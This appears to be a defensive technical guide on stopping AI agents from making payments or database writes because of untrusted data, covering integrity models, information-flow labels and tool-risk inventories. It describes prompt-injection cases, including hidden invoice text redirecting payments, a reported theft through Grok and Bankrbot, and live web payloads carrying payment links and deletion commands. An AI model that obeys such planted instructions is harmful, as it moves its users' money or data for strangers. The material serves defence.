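# Keeping Untrusted Data from Triggering Payments, Database Writes and Infrastructure Changes by AI Agents

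## How outside data comes to move money or change records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Companies and private users connect agents to email accounts, databases, cloud servers and bank accounts, so one request, such as "pay the invoices due this week", can set off a series of operations. To do this work, an agent has to read material that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages, customers' form entries and copies of other firms' records. Anyone who can write that material can influence what the agent does with the user's money and data. One remedy is a checkpoint, which runs outside the model before an operation and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

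Large US banks have found unapproved AI agents operating inside customer accounts, usually after a customer had given an assistant permission and login details, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Several banks now block such agents or limit them to read-only access. Some of the agents went beyond their users' instructions, but the reports do not describe outsiders steering them. The reports also do not establish any financial losses, as TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes.

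### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot by itself send money or edit a database table. The software around it, called the orchestrator, passes text to the model and acts on the model's output.

A run begins when the orchestrator assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next step. At first, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, which are named functions such as "read email" or "send payment". The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request that the orchestrator run one of these functions with given arguments, such as a payee, an account number and an amount for "send payment". The orchestrator runs the function, adds the result to the context and gives the longer context to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the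 orchestrator stops it.

An email that the agent opens in the second round is therefore in the same context as the user's request from the first. In the simplest design, the orchestrator also runs every call the model writes, using the passwords and permissions the developer gave it. If a stranger's email leads the model to write a payment call, nothing in this design stops the orchestrator from sending it to the company's bank.

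That choice is a weak barrier because the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark where an email starts and ends, but the markers are text too, and the model usually respects them because of its training, not because software enforces them. Database engineers addressed a similar problem with prepared statements, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never reads a value as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the whole vulnerability to applications combining developers' instructions and third-party data in one natural-language context.

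Models are less likely to follow hostile instructions in a web page when the page keeps its structural markup. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarize pages containing hostile instructions found on real web pages. Compliance reached 8% among the smaller models when they received plain extracted text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its markup. Even 0.2%, or one reading in 500, is a concern for a page that agents read all day, though the risk to a single user is small. The trials tested summarizing, so they don't show how often such instructions would trigger payments.

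Models can recognize an attack and still start to carry it out. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed a hidden prompt to Manus, a commercial agent. Manus reported the email as malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to follow the instructions before a separate security mechanism stopped it. They went on to exploit a flaw that has since been patched. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one "solves" before moving on.

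### Integrity, as distinct from confidentiality

Computer security distinguishes the confidentiality of data, which concerns who may read it, from its integrity, which concerns who may have written or altered it. The everyday word "secure" covers both. A bank statement left on a train has lost its confidentiality, but its figures are as correct as before. A shop's price list contains no secrets, but if the shopkeeper lets passers-by edit it, the shop will soon be charging whatever prices they enter.

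The main danger to an agent with a payment tool is acting on low-integrity, or untrusted, data, which is data that someone without authority over the action could have written or altered. This matters most for high-impact actions, which are tool calls whose effects are costly, hard to undo or felt by others, such as a payment, a database write or the deletion of a server. Low-integrity data can still be true. Most invoices that arrive by email are honest, but the email itself doesn't prove that they are.

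Where the data is stored also matters little. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their security firm, Blue41, ran on the assistant in a Dutch bank's app. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the entry from the bank's own records. This brought the testers' text into its context, where it could make the assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. This was a demonstration, and no one lost money. But a developer who trusted the whole record because it came from the bank's system would also have trusted the words a stranger had written in it.

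### Injected instructions and false premises

Low-integrity data can change an agent's actions in two ways. One is indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads material containing a hidden instruction and the model follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the money to a different account. This is called "indirect" to distinguish it from cases where the user types the hostile instruction.

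The other is a false premise, an untrue statement that changes the agent's decision without instructing it to do anything. If a web page shows the wrong exchange rate, an agent that relies on the page will pay the wrong amount while doing what its user asked. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for recording what agents do and why, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that influences a decision from information that supports it. They write that a false memory item "can cause an action while supporting nothing".

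An agent that ignored every instruction injected into its data would still send money to the wrong account if the record it consulted contained the wrong account number. Injection gets most of the attention, and much defensive work tries to detect instructions inside data or train models to ignore them. Even if these defenses worked perfectly, they would not stop this payment, because the record contains no instruction and an attacker's account number looks like any other.

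False information has already led people to move large sums, though in the clearest recent case a person made the final decision. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT where to exchange one crypto token for another. ChatGPT gave him a link to an imitation of the real exchange site, where he connected his wallet and signed an approval with no spending limit. By his estimate, about $2.1 million left the wallet on 12 June 2026. An agent with permission to sign transactions could have made the same mistake faster.

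### Attempts on the open web and one completed theft

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes ten payloads that the company's researchers found on live web pages. The seventh is in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, and contains a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the transfer. The tenth uses the page's metadata to point agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Another, visible on its page, is a command to delete files from what looks like a backup directory. The others include a request for a secret key and an instruction to credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows" in any summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* called several of the ten fairly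 innocuous.

The finding shows that people have put such text on public pages, including text aimed at payments, but not that any agent ever paid. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he is describing his general model of how such attacks proceed, and he documents no agent that acted and no money that arrived. He also takes the exact amount and link in the $5,000 payload as a sign that it was ready for use in a real attack. He may be right, although a prankster or a curious researcher could have typed the same details. Forcepoint sells protection against these pages, which is another reason to rely only on what the post documents.

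Broader searches suggest that payloads of this kind were rare. Google looked for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It mostly found pranks, instructions for summarizers, and attempts to get favourable mentions from AI assistants or keep AI crawlers away. The destructive examples were crude, but detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the archive's October 2025 edition, added results from two internet scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Of these, 157 were meant to make the AI reading them issue commands, including some to delete database tables. Their list of objectives has no category for payments.

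Both searches looked for lists of telltale phrases, so they would have missed instructions in unusual wording and could not have found a false premise. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media. The situation may be changing, too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found more sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments.

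Laboratory tests show some of what can happen when a payload reaches an agent. In a Forcepoint experiment, hidden text in an email took over an unguarded summarizer every time, according to Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps, PYMNTS reports in *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

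The best evidence of a completed attack outside the laboratory is a theft on 4 May 2026. It involved Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on X, and Bankrbot, a payment bot that reads posts on X and carries out transfers. Bankr, the firm behind the bot, automatically creates a crypto wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the sequence. The wallet first received a membership token that widened its transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift. The attacker then posted an encoded message. Grok decoded it and published the result, a plain request to Bankrbot to send tokens. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and moved 3 billion DRB tokens,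 worth between $150,000 and $200,000, to the attacker.

Some of this account is second-hand. The original post has disappeared, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly." However, the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and BeInCrypto quotes Bankr's own statement that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. About 80% of the money came back. A stranger's text has therefore moved money through AI systems without authorization at least once. But this is a single case, in a setting where a public post could command a wallet, and it tells us little about how often a malicious invoice would trick a company's payment agent.

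Bankr's developers had given an earlier version of its agent a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, in order to prevent this kind of chain. They left the rule out when they rewrote the agent.

### Three older ideas

The thief, who had no permission to move the tokens, got the transfer by supplying text to Bankrbot, which did have permission. In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy, a term from an article that Norman Hardy published in 1988. Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and that directory also held the computer's billing records. One user gave the billing file as the name for his output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission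 to change that file, even though the user did not, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

An ordinary permission check does not catch this, because it tests only whether the program making the request may write to the file. One party supplied the file's name and another supplied the authority to write to it, but the system did not track which came from whom. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that combines the name of a thing with the right to use it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have named it as an output file. The same problem arises when an agent holds the company's authority to pay and a stranger's email supplies the account number.

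Taint checking keeps track of that difference. The programming language Perl has had a form of it since 1989. Perl treats any value that comes from outside the program, such as the contents of a web form, as tainted, along with any value computed from it. If a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation, Perl halts with an error. In the standard example, a form asks for a name, and a visitor types a name followed by a database command that deletes the table of users. A careless program pastes the whole string into its query. With taint checking switched on for the database, the query never runs, and the programmer has to add a step that makes the value safe. Agent designers have borrowed the rule that taint spreads to computed values, which they call label propagation, but a language model, unlike a Perl program, has no lines of code that show which input went into which output.

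The most general of these ideas is also the oldest. In 1977 Kenneth Biba set out a formal model of integrity, in which every subject (a user or a running program) and every object (a file or a record) has a level on an ordered scale. Bell and LaPadula's model for military secrets stops information from flowing down to people without clearance; Biba's rules turn it round and stop bad data from flowing up. If I(s) is the level of subject s and I(o) the level of object o, the strict version has three rules:

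- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s), known as "no read down";
- s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s), or "no write up";
- s may call on another subject t only if I(t) ≤ I(s).

Suppose a system has two levels, trusted and untrusted, and both the agent and its payment tool are trusted. The agent may call the tool but may not open an email from outside the company, and this restriction makes it useless for paying invoices.

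The low-water-mark version relaxes the reading rule. A subject may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. After s reads o, I(s) becomes min(I(s), I(o)). The other rules then apply at the new level. Our agent may now open the email, but doing so drops it to untrusted, and from then on it may not call the payment tool or write to trusted records. A hidden instruction in the email to pay somebody therefore can't trigger a payment, even if the model tries to follow it.

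The guarantee is strong because it does not depend on recognizing the attack. However, it also prevents the agent from paying honest invoices, since reading an invoice disqualifies the agent from paying it. A practical system therefore needs some form of endorsement, a deliberate and recorded step that raises the trust given to a piece of data after a stated check. Much of the engineering is choosing that check. Biba's levels also describe only who could have tampered with a record, so they do not rule out errors such as a figure mistyped by a trusted clerk.

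### The invoice agent

For example, a company that keeps its money in euros and buys from suppliers abroad might give an agent access to its mailbox, its supplier database and the web. The agent also has two high-impact tools, one that sends payments and one that changes supplier records. On Monday morning, an employee types "pay the invoices due this week".

The agent finds an emailed invoice for $4,800 from a supplier the company knows. It looks up the supplier's bank account number in the company's database, in a record cached some months ago from an outside supplier directory. It then reads an exchange rate of $1.20 to the euro from a web page and works out that the company owes €4,000. It calls the payment tool with the account number and the amount. If all three sources are accurate, the supplier gets its money.

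Each source could also lead to a wrong payment.

Anyone can send an email, so someone imitating the supplier could email an invoice with an injected instruction, hidden text telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record before paying. The agent calls the tool that changes the record, then the tool that sends the payment, and €4,000 goes to the sender. The transfer is hard to spot on a bank statement because the payee's name and the amount are both correct.

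The supplier record could contain false information. Suppose someone broke into the supplier's directory entry and replaced the account number before the company copied the entry. The agent would do exactly what the employee asked and pay a thief, relying on a record in the company's own database, even though the context contained no malicious instruction. Princeton researchers showed how damaging corrupt stored data can be by planting false memories in agents that handled cryptocurrency and redirecting transfers. They found that prompt-based defences were insufficient against the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents can be manipulated into giving away your crypto* (2025).

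The exchange rate could be wrong even without an attacker. If the page mistakenly shows $0.12 to the euro, the agent calculates a debt of €40,000 and sends ten times too much to the right supplier and the right account. A smaller error, such as $1.00 to the euro, would be harder to notice and would still cause an overpayment of €800.

The damage from the first path can also outlast the run that caused it. Once the agent has written the attacker's account number into the supplier record, the payment for that supplier's next legitimate invoice goes to the attacker too, so changing the record can cost the company more than any single payment. By then, the email with the hidden text may no longer be in the agent's context. The attacker's data has moved from an untrusted email into a record that looks trusted, which is the flow that Biba's "no write up" rule forbids.

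## Sorting actions by harm and data by who could have written it

A checkpoint can apply a rule such as "no write up" only if someone has already decided which tool calls need protection and which data to distrust. A developer therefore needs one list of the agent's tools and the harm each could do, and another of the fields the agent reads and who could have written them. If either list is wrong, the checkpoint will let harmful calls through even if its code is correct.

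### What makes an action high-impact

Actions differ in whether and how they can be undone. A deleted file may survive in a backup. A bank transfer usually can't be undone, only refunded, and a refund is a second payment in the other direction that depends on the recipient's cooperation. Database researchers call such a repair a compensating action. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight ways in which an agent's calls can leave the outside world in an inconsistent state, and in several of them the repair itself goes wrong. For example, an agent pays an invoice but never receives the acknowledgment. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it requests a refund instead, it may claim money back for a payment that never went through. It helps to record who has to agree to a reversal, how long a reversal remains possible, and whether the agent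 can check afterwards whether the action took place.

Reversing an action also helps less once outsiders have seen it. In another of the eight cases, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. Similarly, if our invoice agent tells a supplier that €4,000 is on its way and the supplier ships goods in return, cancelling the payment does not undo the shipment.

The other two criteria are the size of the loss and who bears it. An agent that deletes its user's draft harms only that user, but one that alters a supplier's record can leave the supplier unpaid.

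Separate spreadsheet columns for these properties preserve differences that would be lost in a single risk score, because an action can be safer on one property and riskier on another. Trofimov and Novikov compare deleting a record with adding a sum to a balance. Repeating the deletion changes nothing further, but its order relative to other operations matters. Additions can happen in any order, but repeating one adds the sum again.

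The invoice agent's tools for reading emails, records and web pages change nothing themselves, but they bring untrusted text into the context. Sending a payment rates badly on every criterion. Changing a supplier record looks less harmful, because an employee can restore the old value in a minute, no money moves, and nobody outside the company sees the change.

### Small payments and harmless-looking writes

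That ranking is misleading, because the next payment to the supplier will go to whatever account the record contains. A write should have the same impact level as the most harmful action that later relies on the field. Finding that action requires tracing each field to the tools and people that use it. Even a supplier's phone number can need a high impact level, because the accounts department calls it to confirm changes of bank details.

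Calls that are acceptable individually can also be harmful together. Trofimov and Novikov describe a travel-booking agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each call is within the budget, so checking them separately would have allowed both, even though they total €1,600. Both bookings succeed. The agent then abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

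An attacker could exploit this gap. If the company's checkpoint sends only payments above €5,000 to a person, ten false invoices for €4,000 each will go through without anyone seeing them. The inventory should state which quantities to total and over what period, such as euros per payee per week or records deleted per run. The agent's parallel calls have to count toward the same total before any of them goes out.

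### The arguments of a single call

The arguments of a single call can differ greatly in importance. In a payment, the account number determines who gets the money, while the memo only adds text to a statement. A rule that applies to the whole call has to treat them alike. If it blocks every payment with an argument taken from an email, the agent cannot copy an invoice number into the memo. If it allows those payments, the email can also supply the account number.

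*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments instead. Its system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or an account. A *command* is something a computer will execute, such as a database query, and a *credential* is a password or key. Untrusted data must not determine any of these three. *Content*, such as the body of a message, may come from untrusted sources. The remaining roles are *selector*, for arguments that pick out an object, and *control*, for settings that change how the tool behaves. In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page may determine the body of the email, but not the recipient.

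In a payment, the payee's account is a target and the memo is content. The amount doesn't fit neatly into either category, but an error in it directly costs money, so it is safest to protect it as strictly as the account number.

The call as a whole still needs its own entry in the inventory. Fan and colleagues say PACT's guarantee does not cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with only trusted arguments. An injected instruction to delete a server could work this way if the user had mentioned that server for some other reason. Content can also harm its next reader, since the memo our agent writes may end up in the context of the supplier's AI assistant.

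PACT can assign the roles automatically from a tool's name, argument names and description. In a test on 20 real tools, 87.1% of its assignments were correct. That is reasonable for a first draft of a long list of tools, but a person should check the entries for tools that make payments or delete or overwrite data.

### The Model Context Protocol's hints

Some tools come with part of this information already. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools that other people have built. A *server* offers the tools, and a *host*, such as a coding assistant, runs the model and forwards its calls. Since March 2025, server authors have been able to attach hints to each tool. The project's maintainers, writing as Model Context Protocol (2026), explain the four that concern risk:

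- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint` marks a tool whose changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding something. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint` marks a tool that an agent can safely call again with the same arguments. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside entities, as a web search does, and not with a closed domain. The default is true.

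By default, a tool without hints counts as one that may be destructive and may return text written by outsiders. A developer can build a simple policy from the hints. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests allowing read-only, closed-world tools unconditionally, sending destructive ones to the user for review, and labeling the results of open-world tools as untrusted.

The hints have limits that no policy can fix. Whoever runs a malicious server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, which is why the specification has a rule against hosts trusting hints from untrusted servers. A hint also describes the whole tool, so it cannot distinguish a payment's payee from its memo. None of the four hints covers the size of the effect, who bears the loss or whether a refund is possible. Some risks arise only when tools are combined. A tool that searches a mailbox may be harmless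 until the agent can also send what it finds to strangers.

"Destructive" is a confusing word for payments. The maintainers advise server authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. A payment is arguably additive, because it adds a transfer to the ledger and deletes nothing, so an author could follow the advice in good faith and mark a payment tool as non-destructive.

Many tools have no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and that each server in its sample annotated either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov queried 98,291 tools on the servers they could reach in July 2026 and found at least one hint on 74.0% of them. But a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the 98,291 tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint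 drops to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all the tools carried hints that identified an actual destructive operation.

Most hosts ignore the warning anyway. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits and found that a destructive hint changed nothing by default in 39 of them. The paper also estimates that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval: 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step on the server. Its definition of "destructive" is broader than the protocol's and includes sending messages and moving money.

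Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a hint marked the tool as safe. The call would still run without approval in 5.4% of their pairings of a host with a destructive tool, because the server's author had marked the tool read-only or non-destructive. The figure rises to at least 10.6% when they add destructive tools that their software had initially missed. The hints are a useful first draft of the inventory for servers that a company runs itself, but for other servers it is safer to keep the pessimistic defaults regardless of the hints.

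### Deriving rules from a hazard analysis

Going through a list of tools is a poor way to find losses that arise from several tools working together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the losses and works back to the tools. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and autonomous driving to find hazards in the interactions between parts, even when no single part has failed.

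Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people affected. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works as its developer intended.

The analysis starts with a list of everyone who has a stake in the system, including people who never use it, such as the other participants in a meeting. The developers write down what each one values and how it could be lost, such as privacy through a leak of private information or timely notice through a late message. They work out which system behaviours could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each of those. In the calendar case, one requirement is that notification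 emails contain only essential details.

Software cannot reliably check what counts as "essential", so the next step restates the requirement in terms of data and tool calls. Under the restated version, the details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The agent must also send one email to every participant immediately after each change to an event. The developers then decide which data flows and sequences of calls to block, which to require, which to allow without asking, and which need the user's confirmation.

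Using the method on the invoice agent means considering the suppliers, who have no access to the agent but depend on it for their money. One loss is a supplier's payment going to somebody else. This could happen if the agent took an account number from an email and sent the payment there, or if it saved the number in the supplier record and used it a month later. The analysis yields two rules, one that keeps email data out of the payment tool's account argument and another that keeps it out of the record's account field. Someone who began with the tools, and had already classed record changes as mild, could easily miss the second rule. Late payment is also a loss, and a checkpoint that blocked every invoice would cause it.

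The evidence for the method is preliminary. Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a formal language with an analyser that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for violations. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found leaks. With them it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This shows that the rules work in a model the researchers wrote themselves. It doesn't show whether other teams would think of the right losses, and the researchers had not yet built software that enforces the rules on a real agent.

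### Who could have written the field

A rule about "email data" depends on labels. Labeling data by where it is stored, with the web as untrusted and the company's own database as trusted, is a common shortcut that fails when outsiders can add text to the database. A €0.02 transfer to a customer of the Dutch bank bunq carried an attacker's text this way, in a demonstration of phishing rather than of a payment. Vissers and Van hamme report that the assistant already had guardrails, but their text resembled ordinary transaction data and contained no stock attack phrase. MCP hints might not have helped either. A developer could reasonably mark a tool that lists a customer's own transactions as read-only and closed-world, and Microsoft's suggested policy would then allow the call and give no reason to label the result untrusted.

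A better test is who could have written the field. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a research system from Microsoft that attaches labels to the data an agent handles. In the more detailed of their integrity schemes, the label on a piece of data *x* is the set of people who could have written it, W(*x*). When the agent combines *x* with *y*, the result takes the union of the two sets:

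W(*x* and *y* combined) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*)

If Anna and Ben can write to one record, and Ben and a stranger can write to another, a summary of both records may contain text from any of the three.

The simpler labels, trusted and untrusted, depend on this set and on who has authority over the action. If A(*p*) is the set of people with authority over action *p*, then *x* is trusted for *p* when W(*x*) ⊆ A(*p*), that is, when everyone who could have written *x* has that authority. If even one possible writer lacks it, *x* is untrusted for *p*. The same field can therefore be trusted for one action and untrusted for another. If a warehouse clerk may correct delivery addresses but not approve payments, the clerk's entries are trusted for dispatching a parcel but not for paying an invoice.

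The set contains possible writers because the actual author is often unknown. To find them, a developer has to trace every route into the field, including web forms, import jobs, staff screens and the agent's own tools. Fields in the same record can have different possible writers. In a bank's transaction record, the bank's software normally sets the booking date, while the sender writes the description. In an email, anyone can write the body, but mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. Vissers and Van hamme write that a bank should also, by default, not trust payment references, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents or notes in customer-management systems.

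Data can be labeled by where it is stored if that location restricts who can write there. Microsoft's engineers worked with GitHub to label files and issues from public code repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is reasonable as long as only employees write to the private repositories. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into one, the customer's text is labeled as trusted.

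### Web pages, user-supplied fields and cached copies

A scraped web page can contain text from its publisher, anyone who can post a comment or place an advertisement there, and anyone who has broken into the site. The agent often receives the page as one block of text and cannot tell these contributions apart, so the whole page is untrusted. Even a page of exchange rates from a respected publisher is untrusted, because the publisher has no authority over our company's payments.

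Fields in a company's own database are easier to misjudge. Suppose suppliers can update their contact details through a web portal. One row may hold a supplier number that the company's software generated, a payment limit that the finance department set and a contact name that the supplier typed. A single label for the row would either give the supplier's text too much trust or make the payment limit useless. Labelling each column separately solves this in most cases. If data can enter a column by several routes, the column takes the label of the least trusted route.

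The agent itself may be one of those routes. FIDES labels the data a tool writes by combining the labels of the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read. An account number that the agent copies from an email into a supplier record is therefore still untrusted when another run reads it. *PerMIT* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's long-term memory. Each stored value keeps a record of its origin, a list of the tools that may use it and a label based on its source. The label does not become more trusted if the value matches one that is already trusted.

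*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also considers the route a value has taken. It counts consecutive retrievals from untrusted sources and treats two or more as the mark of a laundered injection, one that has passed through several sources before reaching the action. Legitimate data can take such a route too, for instance when an email links to an invoice on the supplier's website, so the count should prompt a check rather than be treated as proof of an attack.

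Third-party data in a cache could have come from anyone able to write to the original source or to the cache. Our company took the supplier's account number from an outside directory, where the directory's staff, the supplier or anyone who had stolen the supplier's login could have written it. The import job has to store the number's origin with it, because no one can work out the origin from the number alone. If the origin is missing, the cautious choice is to treat the data as adversarial, as Agent-Sentry does when it can't resolve the data's source.

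A cached copy also needs a date, because an integrity label records who could have written a value and doesn't change when the value goes out of date. The supplier may have closed the account since the copy was made, or the directory may have discovered a break-in and corrected its entry while the company's copy still contains the thief's number. Old exchange rates cause smaller losses but will probably cause them more often. If the company cached a rate of $1.10 to the euro and the rate is now $1.20, the agent will pay €4,364 for a $4,800 invoice that is now worth €4,000.

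The inventory can set a maximum age for each use, perhaps an hour for an exchange rate and a year for a postal address. An age limit does not make an account number safe, because an attacker may have changed the number shortly before it was copied, in which case an older copy would be safer.

### The transfer amount in AgentDojo's banking task 14

Labelling data based on known attacks is also a mistake. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that includes injection attacks. AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so the researchers added their own. To get a clear baseline, they labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks placed text in it. This rule made the subject of a bank transfer untrusted but the amount and date trusted.

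In banking task 14, the user asked the agent to update a password if it detected a suspicious transaction. The agent fetched the recent transactions, and FIDES showed the model their amounts and dates but hid their subjects. The model judged one transaction suspicious because its amount was high, and changed the password without inspecting any subject. The policy allowed the change because the model had seen only data labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues discuss this among the tasks that FIDES should have blocked, but note that the change broke no policy.

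The policy worked as written, but the label was wrong for this decision. The sender of a transfer chooses its amount, so a stranger could prompt a password change by sending a conspicuous sum, without any hidden text. The stranger would lose the money and gain little. But if the user had told the agent to refund any payment that looked like a mistake, the same label could have cost the user money, for example if the agent sent a refund before the original payment bounced.

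The benchmark's attacks all tried to inject instructions, and the labels were defensible for that threat. If no test attacks a field, outsiders may be unable to write to it, or the test's designers may have had no reason to use it.

### Data that cannot carry an instruction can still be false

A number has no room for a hidden instruction. Costa and colleagues use this property in FIDES, where they rank data types by how much information they can hold, from a yes-or-no value, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy may then let an untrusted yes-or-no value influence a high-impact action, because the attacker controls only one bit. This is a good defence against injected instructions, but the attacker can still use that bit to falsely report that goods have arrived.

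Checking the agent's reasoning doesn't catch forged data either. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that audits whether an agent's action follows from the evidence it has read. If a forged invoice is the only document that gives an account number, paying that account does follow from the evidence, so the payment passes the audit. The paper treats this as a data integrity failure and proposes signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons between records.

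The inventory therefore needs to record each field's format, to show whether the field could carry an instruction, and who could have written it, to show whether an outsider could have falsified it. A narrow format is a good reason to let the model read a field, but it doesn't justify a payment that relies on the field being true.

### The invoice agent's data

The table below assumes that the employee has authority to approve payments and that nobody has yet verified the outside data. The account number, the amount and the exchange rate are all untrusted, so the agent can prepare the payment but cannot send it until they pass a check. The agent can still hold a payment back because of untrusted data, since a false alarm only delays the payment, whereas data that wrongly makes a payment look safe can lose the money.

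| Field | Possible writers | Label | Actions it may influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to "pay the invoices due this week" | The employee | Trusted | Starting the run and choosing to use the payment tool |
| Text of the emailed invoice, including hidden text | Anyone who can send the company an email | Untrusted | Filling in the payment memo |
| Amount on the invoice ($4,800) | Anyone who can send the company an email | Untrusted | Preparing a draft payment |
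| Account number on the invoice | Anyone who can send the company an email | Untrusted | Holding the payment if the number differs from the supplier record |
| Account number in the cached supplier record | The supplier, the directory's staff, anyone who has broken into the directory entry, the company's own staff and the agent | Untrusted | Preparing a draft payment |
| Date on which the company copied the supplier record | The company's import software | Trusted | Fetching a new copy, or holding a payment that relies on an old one |
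| Exchange rate on the web page ($1.20 to the euro) | The page's publisher and anyone else who can alter the page | Untrusted | Showing the employee an estimate in euros |

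## Tracking which data influenced a proposed action

The labels in the invoice agent's inventory describe data as it arrives, but a payment call is new text that the model writes after reading its whole context. Nothing in the call shows whether the email, the supplier record or the web page influenced it, and no one can yet trace that influence precisely inside a language model. Agent designers therefore keep the labels in ordinary software outside the model and combine them using a fixed rule. A cautious rule will count data as an influence even when it had no effect, but loosening the rule risks missing data that influenced the call.

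### The lattice and the join

The rule comes from a model of information flow that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. It arranges the labels in a lattice, which is a set with an order and a way of combining any two members. The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T below U (written T ⊑ U). The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at or above both:

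- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

If our agent combines the employee's request (T) with the emailed invoice (U), the result is untrusted. Biba's model gives the same result, although it ranks untrusted data lowest and takes the minimum, whereas this notation ranks it highest and takes the join.

For labels that are sets of possible writers, the join is the union described earlier. Suppose that an employee and the finance manager both have authority to approve payments. Joining the employee's request with a payment limit that the manager set gives:

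{employee} ⊔ {manager} = {employee, manager}

Everyone in this set may approve payments, so the result is trusted for a payment. If the request is joined with an email from outside, the set includes everyone who can email the company, so the result is untrusted.

### The taint-tracking loop in FIDES

FIDES, Microsoft's research system, applies the join at every step of a run. Costa and colleagues divide the orchestrator into two parts. A planner keeps the conversation history and picks the next step, and a loop queries the model, checks the policy and runs the tools. Both parts are ordinary software. With their basic planner, a run goes as follows:

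1. The loop gives the planner a new message and its label. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted.
2. The planner adds the message to the history and changes the history's label to the join of its old label and the message's label.
3. The loop sends the history to the model and gives the reply the label of the entire history, because it cannot tell which parts the model used.
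4. If the reply is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the reply's label.
5. The loop checks the call against the policy. For a high-impact action, the join of the call's label and all its arguments' labels must be T.
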